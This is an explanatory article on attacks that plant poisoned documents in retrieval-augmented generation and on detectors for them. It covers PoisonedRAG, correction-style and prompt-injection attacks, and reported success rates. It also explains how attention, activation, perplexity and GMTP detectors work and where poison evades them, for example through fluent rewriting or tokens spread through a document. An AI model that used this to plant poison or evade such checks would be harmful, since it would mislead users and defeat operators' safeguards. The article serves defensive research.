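# Finding the poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation

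## How poisoned documents change a retrieval-based answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for each question and a language model answers from them. Without these documents, the model has only the knowledge it learned in training, which stops at a certain date and is thin on specialised subjects. The operator supplies a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia pages or a company's internal files, and the model receives the most relevant ones along with the question. The operator can update the collection without retraining the model, which is much of the reason search engines and company assistants use RAG.

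This design also lets anyone who can write to the collection try to change the answers. Researchers call this poisoning, and a poisoned document is one that an attacker has planted or altered to make the system give the answer they want. Defenders want to find and remove these documents. It is still an open question how far they can do this document by document, and how often they can establish only that the evidence as a whole is disturbed.

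### From a question to an answer

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, divide the process into a retrieval phase and a generation phase. Before anyone asks anything, the system converts every document in its collection (the corpus) into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures roughly what the text is about. Most operators first cut long documents into shorter passages. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way, and a component called the retriever compares the question's embedding with those of the documents. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the resulting similarity score as

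S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where Q is the question, T is a text from the corpus, f_Q and f_T are the programs that produce the embeddings, and Sim is a standard measure of closeness between two lists of numbers, usually the cosine or the dot product. The retriever keeps the k texts with the highest scores. These form the retrieved set, and k is often 5 or 10. Some systems then run a reranker, a slower model that reads each candidate passage alongside the question and reorders the list. Finally the system pastes the retrieved set and the question into one prompt, and the language model, here called the generator, writes the answer.

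The similarity score measures whether a text is about the same subject as the question, not whether the text is true, so a false statement about the right subject can score as well as a correct one.

### Who can add a document

An attacker needs no access to the language model, only a way to get text into a source the corpus draws from. Zou and colleagues list as possible attackers a Wikipedia editor, someone who runs a website or posts fake news that a crawler will pick up, and an employee who can write to a private company database. For Wikipedia, they cite an earlier study's conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. Neither that estimate nor the experiments discussed below, in which the researchers planted the poison themselves, measures how often anyone poisons a working system.

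Insiders are hard to defend against because their documents arrive through a trusted channel and under a trusted name. Arzanipour and colleagues also classify attackers by what they know. The strongest type can inspect the model and knows at least part of the document collection, so this attacker can test a text before planting it.

### The Arden Bridge

Suppose someone asks a RAG system what year the fictional Arden Bridge opened. The correct answer is 1931. The retriever returns five documents.

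| Document | What it contains about the opening | Status |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Gives the year as 1931 | Clean |
| D2 | Gives the year as 1931 | Clean |
| D3 | Describes the bridge but gives no year | Clean |
| D4 | Recently added; the record has been corrected to 1957 | Poisoned |
| D5 | Recently added; the record has been corrected to 1957 | Poisoned |

The generator now has two documents supporting each answer, and the two supporting the wrong one also include a reason to discount the others. The model's training data probably contains little about an obscure bridge, so the generator has little other evidence to use. Given these documents, 1957 is a reasonable answer.

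The same five documents, word for word, could also result from a genuine correction. An archivist might have found in the council minutes that the bridge opened in 1957, and two websites might then have updated their pages. In that case, D4 and D5 would be the most valuable documents in the set, and a detector that removed them would preserve the old mistake.

### What a poisoned document has to do

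Most later work takes PoisonedRAG as its reference attack. Zou (2024) posted the first version on 12 February 2024, and the peer-reviewed paper followed in August 2025. For the attack to work, the poisoned text must score highly enough to be retrieved (the retrieval condition) and then lead the generator to the false answer (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues built each poisoned text from two parts, one to match the question and one, written by a language model, to state the false answer as fact.

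PoisonedRAG tested its attack on 100 questions from each of three public datasets: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose corpora come from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO, whose corpus comes from the web. The attack added five poisoned texts per question to a corpus of 2.7 to 8.8 million clean ones, and the retriever fetched five texts for each question. Without access to the retriever, and with Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the attack produced the attacker's chosen false answer for 97% of the Natural Questions items, 99% for HotpotQA and 91% for MS-MARCO. The lowest success rate in this setting across all eight language models tested was 88%.

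The comparison attacks show that both conditions matter. On Natural Questions, texts that just repeated the question filled every place in the retrieved set but changed only 3% of the answers. Texts that stated the false answer, with nothing added to match the question, filled about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time.

The full attack took 96% of the places, so the generator hardly ever received a clean document. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that such a test measures whether a model follows text the attacker controls, but barely measures whether it can weigh conflicting evidence. The objection is fair. In the Arden Bridge case, three of the five documents are clean, so the generator has a conflict to resolve, and the 97% is a poor guide to how often it would resolve it wrongly.

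### What researchers have found since

Later results for the same attack are lower and vary widely, and most come from preprints that have not been peer reviewed. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, re-ran PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and got a 62% success rate. They attribute the lower rate to the change of language model, which they made because PaLM 2 was no longer available. When they added more texts with the correct answer to the corpus, the success rate fell to 11% with a medium number of additions and 3% with a large number.

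Much of that drop happened in the retriever, where the added correct texts displaced poisoned ones. The score for retrieving poisoned texts (1 means they filled every place) fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19. In the original dataset, the retriever finds only one correct text for most questions. Poisoning is therefore most dangerous for facts with few sources, which include the Arden Bridge example and probably much of the information in companies' internal files.

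How a system prepares documents also affects whether poisoning works. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a poisoned document's similarity to the question remains in its best passage after the system splits the document. At their smallest passage size, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.32, below the level of about 0.70 at which they estimated a reranker reliably promotes a passage. In *Confundo* (2026), slight rephrasing halved the effectiveness of existing attacks. Neither result is very reassuring for defenders. Short documents can avoid being split, and poisoned documents that Nie and colleagues designed with splitting in mind kept a median of 0.81. *Confundo* warns that operators who test their systems with older attacks may get a false sense of security.

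Newer language models are better at resisting some kinds of poison, but not all. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared eight models, with one text planted per question. The PoisonedRAG attack, which plainly asserts the false answer, worked on 61–73% of questions with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and on 30–46% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But a version of CorruptRAG that presents the false answer as an update to an outdated record still worked on 69–91% of questions with GPT-5.5. CorruptRAG comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and needs only one document per question. D4 and D5 are poison of this sort.

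The attack's success also depends on the design of the rest of the system. Korn tested the same update-style attack on 921 questions with the same language model inside four designs, each time with one poisoned document. The ordinary design, which retrieves once and then answers, gave the false answer 81.9% of the time. A design in which the model works through a much larger body of text piece by piece gave it 24.4% of the time. The two designs were about equally accurate on clean documents. Poisoning therefore has no single success rate, and a reported rate is meaningful only alongside the corpus, the model and the number of planted documents.

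### False facts, instructions and blocking documents

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG both plant ordinary statements that are false, and the generator uses them as it would any other evidence. The statement can assert the falsehood directly or present it as a correction. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied corrections and reported success rates between 61% and 91% across three datasets and four models. Its corpora were very small, however (between 115 and 127 clean passages for Natural Questions), so those rates may not carry over to a collection of millions of passages.

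Planted instructions, by contrast, are commands in a document that tell the language model what to answer, and the attack succeeds if the model obeys. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Its effect depends heavily on the model. Zhurekbay and colleagues measured success rates of 91–99% with GPT-5.2 but only 34–43% with DeepSeek-V4-flash. A command also looks out of place in an encyclopedia article, which makes it easier to detect. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught most injected instructions with few false alarms. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a similar finding by Giri and colleagues, whose checker reliably blocked instructions but had trouble with documents in which only one name or value was altered, as when 1931 is changed to 1957.

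A third kind of document is meant to stop the system from answering at all. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) counts a question as jammed if the system answers it before the blocking document enters the corpus but not afterwards. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, three such attacks blocked between 59% and 87% of the targeted Natural Questions items, but only 1–5% once the corpus held a medium number of extra correct texts. Planted false facts are the harder problem for a detector, because users notice a missing answer but have no reason to suspect a statement that the Arden Bridge opened in 1957.

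### Measuring attacks and detectors

The percentages above are attack success rates, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Researchers often count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response. Zou and colleagues checked this automatic count by hand and found it roughly accurate, though for GPT-4 on Natural Questions it was 97% and the human count was 92%. The automatic count is less reliable when the poisoned document is written as a correction. It would record a response that the bridge "opened in 1931, although two recent pages give 1957" as a successful attack, even though that is a good answer.

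Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, separated responses that merely mention the false answer from those that endorse it, and found that which of these counts as a successful attack can change which defence ranks best. They also found that defences sometimes introduce the false answer into responses that would not otherwise have contained it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* points out that a refusal normally counts as a failed attack, so a defence can bring the attack success rate close to zero by declining to answer most questions.

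The attack success rate describes the whole system and doesn't measure whether anyone has found the poisoned document, so detection needs its own measures. A detector typically gives each document a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Its miss rate is the share of poisoned documents it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean documents it flags. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 documents, of which 50 are poisoned, and flags 40 of the poisoned ones and 95 clean ones. Its miss rate is 20% and its false-positive rate is 10%. Even at these rates, 95 of the 135 flagged documents, or about 70%, are clean.

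Raising the threshold would flag fewer clean documents but let more poisoned ones through. A detector's operating point is the threshold it uses, together with the two error rates that threshold produces. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. An operator still has to run a detector at a particular threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can differ considerably at the low false-positive rates that a busy system needs.

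## Telling that evidence is contaminated and telling which document is at fault

A detector's miss rate can be stated only after specifying what the detector classifies, which may be a single document, the five documents retrieved for one question, or a collection that serves thousands of questions. Papers call all of these "detection", but a method that does well at one can be nearly useless at another. The table lists four possible verdicts, from least to most precise.

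| Verdict on | Example from the Arden Bridge | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence environment, meaning all the evidence behind many questions | Documents about bridges contradict each other more than they used to | Stop taking in new documents and audit the collection |
| The retrieved set for one question | Something is wrong among D1 to D5 | Withhold the answer or attach a warning |
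| A document | D4 and D5 are poisoned | Remove them or give them less weight |
| A passage | The sentence in D4 that gives 1957 is false | Cut the sentence and keep the rest |

A set-level alarm indicates that poison affects the retrieved set, or the answer drawn from it, without identifying the document at fault. Localization identifies the document or passage. Identifying the passage matters most when an attacker has changed one figure in a long, otherwise sound report, because deleting the whole report would also remove everything true in it.

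Identifying a poisoned document also establishes that the set containing it is contaminated. An alarm on a set of five documents doesn't identify the poisoned ones, since 31 combinations are possible. Using a document detector to judge whole sets also produces more false alarms, because one wrongly flagged document is enough to flag a clean set. If its errors are independent, a detector with a 2% false-positive rate per document will wrongly flag about 10% of clean five-document sets and about 18% of clean ten-document sets.

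### What an average over many claims can reveal

An invented example shows how judging the environment can succeed where judging one claim fails. Suppose a detector gives each claim (a statement that can be true or false) a score for how much the documents about it disagree. The scores average 0.30 in clean evidence, since honest sources also disagree, and 0.36 in poisoned evidence. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.20.

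For a single claim, the two distributions overlap almost completely. The AUROC for telling claims with poisoned evidence from claims with clean evidence is

Φ((0.36 − 0.30) / (0.20 × √2)) = Φ(0.21) ≈ 0.58,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. To hold the false-positive rate at 5%, the operator has to set the threshold at about 0.63, and only about 9% of the poisoned claims score higher than that. If one claim in a hundred rests on poisoned evidence, fewer than 2% of the flagged claims will be poisoned ones.

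The average score of 400 claims has a standard error of 0.20/√400 = 0.01. If the evidence for all 400 is poisoned, the average still moves by 0.06, or six standard errors. A threshold of about 0.316 gives the same 5% false-positive rate and catches practically every contaminated environment. Averaging only 120 claims would still catch about 95% of them.

This is a favourable case. If the attacker poisons the evidence for only 40 of the 400 claims, the average moves by 0.006, and the detection rate at the same false-positive rate drops to about 15%. Claims that draw on the same documents also tend to have similar scores, so 400 of them carry less information than 400 independent claims. Even a correlation of 0.05 between claims increases the standard error to about 0.046, and the detector then catches 37% of fully poisoned environments. The operator must also know the clean average. A month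 of questions about a contested subject could raise the average to 0.36 without any attack.

Averaging therefore works much better for a broad campaign than for an attack on a few chosen questions, which is the kind PoisonedRAG simulates. It also doesn't help identify which claims are affected. In a partly poisoned environment, the operator may be sure that something is wrong but still have only the original score, with its AUROC of 0.58, to decide which claims to check.

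### Why disagreement cannot pick the false side

Averaging overcomes noise, but localization has a second difficulty that remains even with perfect measurement. A checker that never misjudges whether two texts contradict each other would compare the five Arden Bridge documents in ten pairs. D1 and D2 give 1931, D4 and D5 give 1957, and D3 gives no year, so four of the ten pairs conflict and the disagreement score is 0.4.

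Now suppose instead that the bridge opened in 1957 and that D1 and D2 are the planted documents. The same four pairs conflict, and the score is still 0.4. Any rule that uses only the disagreement must therefore flag the same documents in both cases. If it flags D4 and D5, it is right in the first case but removes the two correct documents in the second. When both cases are equally likely, the rule is right half the time, however good the contradiction checker is.

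Scoring each document separately by how many others it contradicts doesn't help. D1, D2, D4 and D5 each contradict two others, and D3 contradicts none, so the score only separates the documents that give a year from the one that doesn't. If the attacker replaces D3 with a third document giving 1957, each true document contradicts three others and each false one contradicts only two. A detector that treated contradiction as suspicious would then rate both true documents as more suspicious than all three false ones, giving an AUROC of 0 for that set.

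To find which documents are poisoned, a detector must therefore also use some difference between false documents and true ones. Several such differences are available, but each depends on an assumption that can fail.

| Asymmetry | What the defender assumes | How it can fail for the Arden Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Number of documents on each side | The attacker cannot outnumber the honest sources | The set is split two against two |
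| Features of the text | Planted text differs in wording, or in how it matches the question | A genuine correction would use the same words |
| Knowledge from outside the set | The model or a reference work already has the fact | Few sources cover an obscure bridge |
| Influence on the answer | Poison moves the answer more than honest evidence does | A genuine correction ought to move the answer too |
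| Records of origin | Poison comes from sources that the operator has not approved | An insider's documents come from an approved source, and a genuine correction may not |

Unlike the others, records of origin don't require the defender to judge what a document says. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a master's thesis, tested a filter that admitted only passages from registered documents. No passage from a planted document reached the model, but some planted content did, through summaries the system had built earlier. The filter would also have withheld passages from a genuine amendment that was not registered.

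### Alarms from inside the generator

Several detectors look for an asymmetry in how the language model processes the documents. D-SCAN, from Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, a preprint, uses attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next one. The detector adds up the attention that falls on each document and divides by the document's length. It then converts the results into shares w₁ to w_k that sum to 1, and computes their entropy:

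H = −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ.

Entropy is highest when every document gets the same share of attention and falls as attention concentrates on fewer documents. With five documents at 0.2 each, H is about 1.61 (using natural logarithms). If one document gets 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, H drops to about 1.23. Ren and colleagues found lower entropy on average when the set contained poison, and they call this attention collapse. D-SCAN feeds the entropy and related measures for documents and single words into a linear classifier.

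D-SCAN was tested on three datasets of questions that need facts from more than one document. Each clean evidence set had five Wikipedia passages, and in each poisoned set two of the five were PoisonedRAG texts. When the model generated ten answers per question, the AUROC was 0.93 on 2Wiki, 0.83 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on Musique. With a single answer, it was between 0.80 and 0.88. D-SCAN also detected attacks that had failed to change the answer, so it can warn an operator before any user sees an error.

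These are good results for a set-level alarm, with some reservations. Half of the test sets were poisoned, and the paper gives no miss rate at a low false-positive rate. The density measure divides by length, so part of the signal could come from a difference in length between planted texts and Wikipedia passages, and the paper reports no control for that. The evidence on which features matter is mixed. Removing the document-level measures hurt performance more on 2Wiki and slightly more on Musique, but removing the word-level measures hurt it more on HotpotQA (0.75 against 0.80).

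The entropy cannot show which document is poisoned, because its value is the same whichever document gets the share of 0.6. It is also the same whether the model concentrates on the one passage that answers the question or on a lie. The attention shares would be the natural basis for locating the poisoned document. Ren and colleagues say that D-SCAN can also locate it, but they do not report how often it identifies the right one.

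*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) examines activations, the numbers that a model computes at each of its layers. It records them at the last word of the input, just before the model starts its answer. A neural network trained on labelled examples compares these activations with a small stored collection, and the response gets the label of the closest match. Across five models and three datasets, the method caught between 97.0% and 99.9% of poisoned responses, with false-positive rates between 0.1% and 7.0%.

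RevPRAG's detection rate stayed above 96% when Tan and colleagues varied the number of planted texts from one to five. With one planted text and Mistral-7B as the generator, it caught 98.9% of poisoned responses and wrongly flagged 2.2% of correct ones. They state that the method only classifies responses as correct or poisoned. An operator would know with high confidence that a flagged answer was bad but would still have five documents to search.

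The training examples also make the task easier than it would be in practice. In the "correct" examples, the model received accurate documents and answered correctly. In the "poisoned" examples, it received poisoned documents and gave the attacker's answer. This leaves out poisoned sets that failed to produce the attacker's answer, and unpoisoned but outdated documents that led the model to a wrong answer. Since the model's answer is wrong in every poisoned example, the network may partly be recognising wrong answers rather than poisoning.

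When Ren and colleagues tested RevPRAG, its AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.75. Their test included failed attacks, which may explain some of the gap between the two sets of results, but they also used different questions and a different proportion of poisoned documents, and researchers have an interest in their own method coming out ahead. A new system needs its own test, because neither set of results may hold there.

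### Confidence is a poor alarm

Another method, which takes less computation, is to ask the model how sure it is, since conflicting evidence should in theory lower its confidence. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tested this with LightRAG, an open-source system that retrieves from both text passages and an automatically built graph of facts. The model answered 150 questions about UK building regulations three times each and rated its confidence in every answer from 1 to 5. It did this with a clean collection and again with one containing five planted passages for each of half the questions.

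On the clean collection, the rating only weakly separated correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.650. On the poisoned collection, the AUROC was 0.489, no better than guessing. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.104 to 0.309. Answers with the top rating were correct 91.4% of the time on the clean collection and 61.6% on the poisoned one.

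The same ratings did change in the aggregate. The model gave its top rating to 95% of its answers on the clean collection and 75% on the poisoned one. An operator who knew the usual figure would have noticed that drop within a few hundred answers. The ratings are much less useful for judging single answers. The published counts give a probability of about 0.60 that an answer from the poisoned collection is rated lower than one from the clean collection, counting ties as half. This is very close to the 0.58 in the invented example above and comes from real data, though from only one system and one model.

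Other measures of confidence also fail, and some are higher when they should be lower. Ren and colleagues found that their model assigned higher probabilities to its own words when it answered from poisoned evidence, and that ten answers to the same question were more alike. A detector that flagged low confidence would therefore have favored the poisoned answers. The thesis also tested a separate checker of whether the cited documents supported each answer. Without the filter on origins, the checker's confidence ranked correct answers below incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.21, because a planted document that gives the year as 1957 strongly supports the answer 1957.

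### One bad document in an average

Some detectors do score each document, then merge the scores into one verdict and lose the information on the way. The Trust Index is a clear case. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, define it as

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P),

and treat a response as suspect when T falls below 0.5. F measures how well the documents support the generated answer, C measures how far the documents agree with one another, and P is the estimated probability of poison. To get P, the system scores each document on signs such as override phrases, odd formatting and internal contradictions. It then takes an average in which documents more similar to the question count for more. The purpose of the weighting is to stop a barely relevant but suspicious document from condemning the whole set.

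In a constructed case, five documents are equally relevant. One has a poison probability of 0.95 and the other four have 0.05, so the average is 0.23. If F is 0.9 and C is 0.8, then T is 0.83, far above the threshold. T would have been 0.88 if all five documents had scored 0.05, so the document that the detector was almost certain was poisoned lowered T by less than 0.05.

The averaging happens twice, once across documents and once across the three terms. Because of the second average, even a P of 1 could lower T by only 0.25. Giri and colleagues correct for this with a "dampener", which multiplies T by a factor that falls steadily from 1 to 0.6 as P rises above 0.70. In their example, P is 0.9 and T is 0.59, and the dampener lowers T to 0.43, below the threshold. It does not help in the constructed case, because the bad document would need about 72% of the total weight to push P above 0.70.

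Merging lowered the detection rate in the actual tests. In a run with 100 questions, about 15 of them poisoned by a mixture of methods, the poison score alone caught eight of the poisoned cases (53%). The full index caught two (13%) without the dampener and six (40%) with it. The full index produced no false alarms, while one in five of the poison score's alarms was false. With so few poisoned cases, the exact percentages mean little, but the lower detection rate fits the arithmetic.

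The constructed case does not describe how the system treats every attack. Giri and colleagues report an average P of about 0.99 for sets containing planted instructions, which the system catches reliably. Under the averaging formula, P can be that high only if nearly all the weight lies on documents that score close to 1. Either the planted instructions also raised the scores of neighbouring documents, or the software combined the scores in some other way. When the attacker had only swapped a name or a number, P averaged about 0.32 and the system caught none of the 15 cases. The document scores in those cases were already low, so no way of combining them would have helped.

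The same study shows how easily scoring can confuse a verdict on the retrieved set with a verdict on a single document. A test question counts as poisoned only if the attacker altered the document that belongs to it. Sometimes a question with an unaltered document retrieved an altered neighbour, and the Trust Index fell. Giri and colleagues describe this as correct for security, since the surroundings are contaminated, but say it lowers precision. Whether the alarm was an error depends on whether the detector was supposed to judge the retrieved set or the question's own document.

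### Learning document scores from labels on sets

A defender can avoid the dilution by judging the retrieved set by its most suspicious document. In the constructed case, the maximum score stays at 0.95 however many harmless documents are added. Multi-instance learning, which trains a model when labels exist for groups of items but not for the items themselves, uses the same idea. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-RAG, which applies multi-instance learning to the reranker's activations for each retrieved chunk.

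In its standard form, multi-instance learning treats the retrieved set as a bag that is positive if at least one chunk in it is poisoned. The model gives each chunk a score pᵢ, and a combining rule turns these into a score for the bag, such as

p(set) = max(p₁, …, p_k) or p(set) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k).

Training compares only p(set) with the label. Chunks like D1 and D3 also appear in clean sets, where high scores would cause errors, so training pushes their scores down. The scores of chunks like D4 can rise without penalty because those chunks appear only in poisoned sets. After enough sets, the model has learned to score individual documents, although only the sets were labeled.

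The missing asymmetry comes from comparing many sets, so the model can only learn what tends to distinguish poisoned sets from clean ones in its training data. If the clean sets contain hardly any genuine corrections, a model trained on attacks like the one in D4 may learn to flag corrections in general. It could also give a high score to something harmless that always accompanies the poison.

Moradi and colleagues tested CEG-RAG on MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. It detected over 85% of poisoned sets and localized over 88.4% of the suspicious chunks, with false-positive rates they describe as very low. The first percentage counts sets and the second counts chunks, so the higher figure for localization doesn't necessarily mean it was the easier task. Replacing the flagged chunks before the model answered cut the attack success rate by an average of 88.74%.

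How strong the localization result is depends on the training labels. If the labels covered only whole sets, the result would show that set-level information can be enough to find individual documents, which would be very useful to operators who know which past answers were bad but have never traced the cause. If someone also labelled the individual chunks, CEG-RAG would be closer to an ordinary classifier, and the operator would need known poison to train it. The technique's name doesn't show which labels were used, because developers can add chunk labels to a multi-instance model. Moradi and colleagues have published their code, and anyone planning to use the method should check it to see which labels are needed. In both cases, the scores reflect the attacks used in training, and an adaptive attacker may write poison that produces different activations.

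### Experiments that vary the whole environment

Researchers can also measure contamination from the outside by keeping the questions fixed and changing the evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for fact checking in the preprint *GPE*. They focused on generative engine optimization, the practice of writing web pages so that AI search tools will find and cite them, which attackers can use to spread falsehoods. Their benchmark has 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life. The fact-checking system receives three documents for each claim, and the researchers replace none, one, two or all three with poisoned ones. The system then chooses one of six verdicts, from true through half true to false, or uncertain.

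The most damaging attack on average took real articles and changed a decisive name, date, quantity or relation. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged each claim in a single step, its accuracy fell from 52.7% on clean evidence to 39.2% with one altered document, 30.4% with two and 8.8% with three. More elaborate procedures did not reliably help. RAFTS builds arguments for and against each claim before deciding, but GPT-5.4's accuracy with this method fell from 51.7% to 9.2% after a single replacement.

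Altering one document lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 39.2% over 638 claims, a drop far too large to be chance. But a wrong verdict on any one claim is weak evidence of poison, because the system gets 47% of claims wrong on clean evidence and 61% wrong with one altered document. Wang and colleagues could compute accuracy because people had already verified the labels, while someone running a live system usually has no such labels to check the verdicts against.

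GPE's scores measure robustness, not localization. A system can get full marks by ignoring all three documents and relying on what it learned in training, and it can lose marks after correctly identifying the altered document if it then chooses "mostly false" where the label is "false". Two of the four conditions cannot test localization at all, because either none of the documents is poisoned or all three are. When all three are poisoned, there is no clean document to compare them with, so agreement among the documents, or among several models reading them, is not evidence that they are accurate.

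Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, another preprint, because they follow what the system does as it works. They studied ten agents, language models that search the web in several rounds, open pages and then recommend a product. Each agent worked in a clean environment of 72,039 real pages and in three poisoned ones, each with 770 added pages promoting invented brands. At the first level of poisoning, the added pages simply assert the false claim. At the second they work it into an ordinary guide or review, and at the third they add apparent support such as ratings, certificates and test reports.

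The main measure is how often an agent that has seen the poison ends up endorsing a fake brand. With a prompt that warned the agents about unreliable evidence, the pooled rate rose from 28.6% at the first level to 36.3% at the second and 38.6% at the third. The agents looked for and opened independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of runs at every level, compared with about 2% without the warning, but at the higher levels this checking changed the recommendation less often. Among runs in which an agent first accepted the claim and then found independent evidence, 82% recovered at the first level and 67% at the other two, but these figures are weak evidence because they come from only 11, 9 and 3 runs.

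In the study, a second language model, told which brands are fake, reads the record of each run and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for whether the agent recognised unverifiable or falsely independent evidence. Without the warning, the average fell from 1.02 at the first level to 0.33 at the third. This score covers the run as a whole and does not measure localization. An agent can earn points by remarking that the reviews look coordinated, without saying which pages are planted, and the score does not count how many honest pages the agent dismissed along with them.

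An agent's final answer is also poor evidence of whether it has identified the poison. Claude Opus 4.8, with the warning, averaged 1.92 out of 2 for recognition across the three levels but still endorsed a fake brand in 17% to 33% of the runs where it had seen one. In a separate comparison of two models, searching in several rounds instead of once reduced endorsements, but recognition scores changed little. Bi and colleagues kept a hidden label in their records for every planted page, so a localization test could be run on the same runs. Each agent would mark every page it opened as sound or suspect, and the test would count the planted pages it missed and the genuine ones it rejected.

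## Examining each document on its own

The simplest way to find a poisoned document, and the one that requires the least computation, is to examine each document without considering the others the retriever fetched. Some of these checks don't need the question either, so an operator can run them once, when a document enters the collection. Most of the checks rely on planted text differing from legitimate text in its wording or in how it matches questions, so they miss poisoned documents that don't.

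### Perplexity filtering

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads one token at a time (a word or a piece of a word) and gives each a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity filter removes every document whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable and has low perplexity, while a string of unrelated word fragments has very high perplexity.

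Some attacks produce strings of this kind. An attacker who has a copy of the retriever can search for tokens that raise a document's similarity to the question, whether or not those tokens make sense. But the filter won't detect a false paragraph written in ordinary prose, because a sentence saying that the Arden Bridge opened in 1957 is about as predictable as one saying it opened in 1931.

Because perplexity is an average, a garbled stretch can also go unnoticed in a long document. Suppose a 200-token passage has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker inserts 20 tokens that would score 10,000 on their own. The whole passage then scores only about 35, which is well within the range of legitimate text full of names or technical terms. In a 50-token passage with the same initial perplexity, the insertion would raise the score to about 118.

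*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-2, a small, old language model, to measure the perplexity of several kinds of poison. The tests used Natural Questions and FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers. The perplexity ranges cover four retrievers.

| Text | Average perplexity, Natural Questions | Average perplexity, FiQA |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 143 | 143 |
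| Searched tokens in one place | 113 to 5,726 | 86 to 466 |
| Searched tokens spread through the document | 392 to 12,021 | 252 to 1,095 |
| The question itself added | 119 | 100 |
| Fluent rewriting by a trained language model | 74 | 53 |

The last two kinds of poison have lower perplexity than clean text on average, so a threshold low enough to catch them would probably remove most of the clean documents first. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that perplexity does detect poison made with searched tokens. Their averages only partly support this, because in three of the eight combinations of dataset and retriever, poison with the tokens in one place also scored below clean text. The miss rate can't be calculated from averages alone, because it depends on how widely the scores vary.

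### Why results for PoisonedRAG differ

Published results on detecting PoisonedRAG seem to contradict each other. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning from Zou and colleagues that a perplexity filter may also remove legitimate documents. Yet in the paper's own tests, such a filter removed 99.6% to 100% of the PoisonedRAG documents that the retriever had fetched and hardly affected the ranking of clean documents.

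The attack has two versions, which explains most of the difference. If the attacker has the retriever, a token search produces the part of the document that matches the question. Otherwise, that part is the question itself. Kim and colleagues tested the version with the token search, but the 97% success rate on Natural Questions came from the other version, and the averages in the table suggest that a perplexity filter would catch few of its documents. A detection rate for "PoisonedRAG" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was tested.

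The threshold and the language model that computes the perplexity also matter. Kim and colleagues' filter did much worse on Adversarial Decoding, an attack that uses a language model to choose its tokens and favours natural-sounding ones. The filter removed 55% of that attack's poisoned documents on Natural Questions, 62% on HotpotQA and 21% on MS-MARCO.

### GMTP

Kim and colleagues designed Gradient-based Masked Token Probability (GMTP) to detect poisoned documents whose odd tokens are few or partly disguised. It tests only the tokens that contributed most to the document's retrieval. The procedure has five steps.

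1. For each token t in a retrieved document T, compute how strongly the similarity score S(Q, T) responds to a small change in that token's embedding e_t. This is the length of the gradient, g_t = ‖∇S(Q, T)‖₂, taken with respect to e_t.
2. Keep the tokens whose g_t is above the document's average, up to a maximum of N = 10.
3. Replace each of these tokens in turn with a blank. Ask a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks from the words on both sides, how probable the original token is. Kim and colleagues used BERT, which is far smaller than the generator.
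4. Average the M = 5 lowest probabilities. This is the document's P-score.
5. Remove the document if its P-score is below a threshold τ. To set τ, average the P-scores of documents known to be relevant to 1,000 training questions and multiply by λ = 0.1.

Averaging only the five worst tokens prevents 200 ordinary words from masking 20 strange ones, as they can with perplexity. But the filter is sensitive to M, the number of tokens averaged. A clean document may contain a rare surname that BERT could never predict, so a small M causes the filter to remove relevant documents. A large M includes natural words in the average, which lets poisoned documents through.

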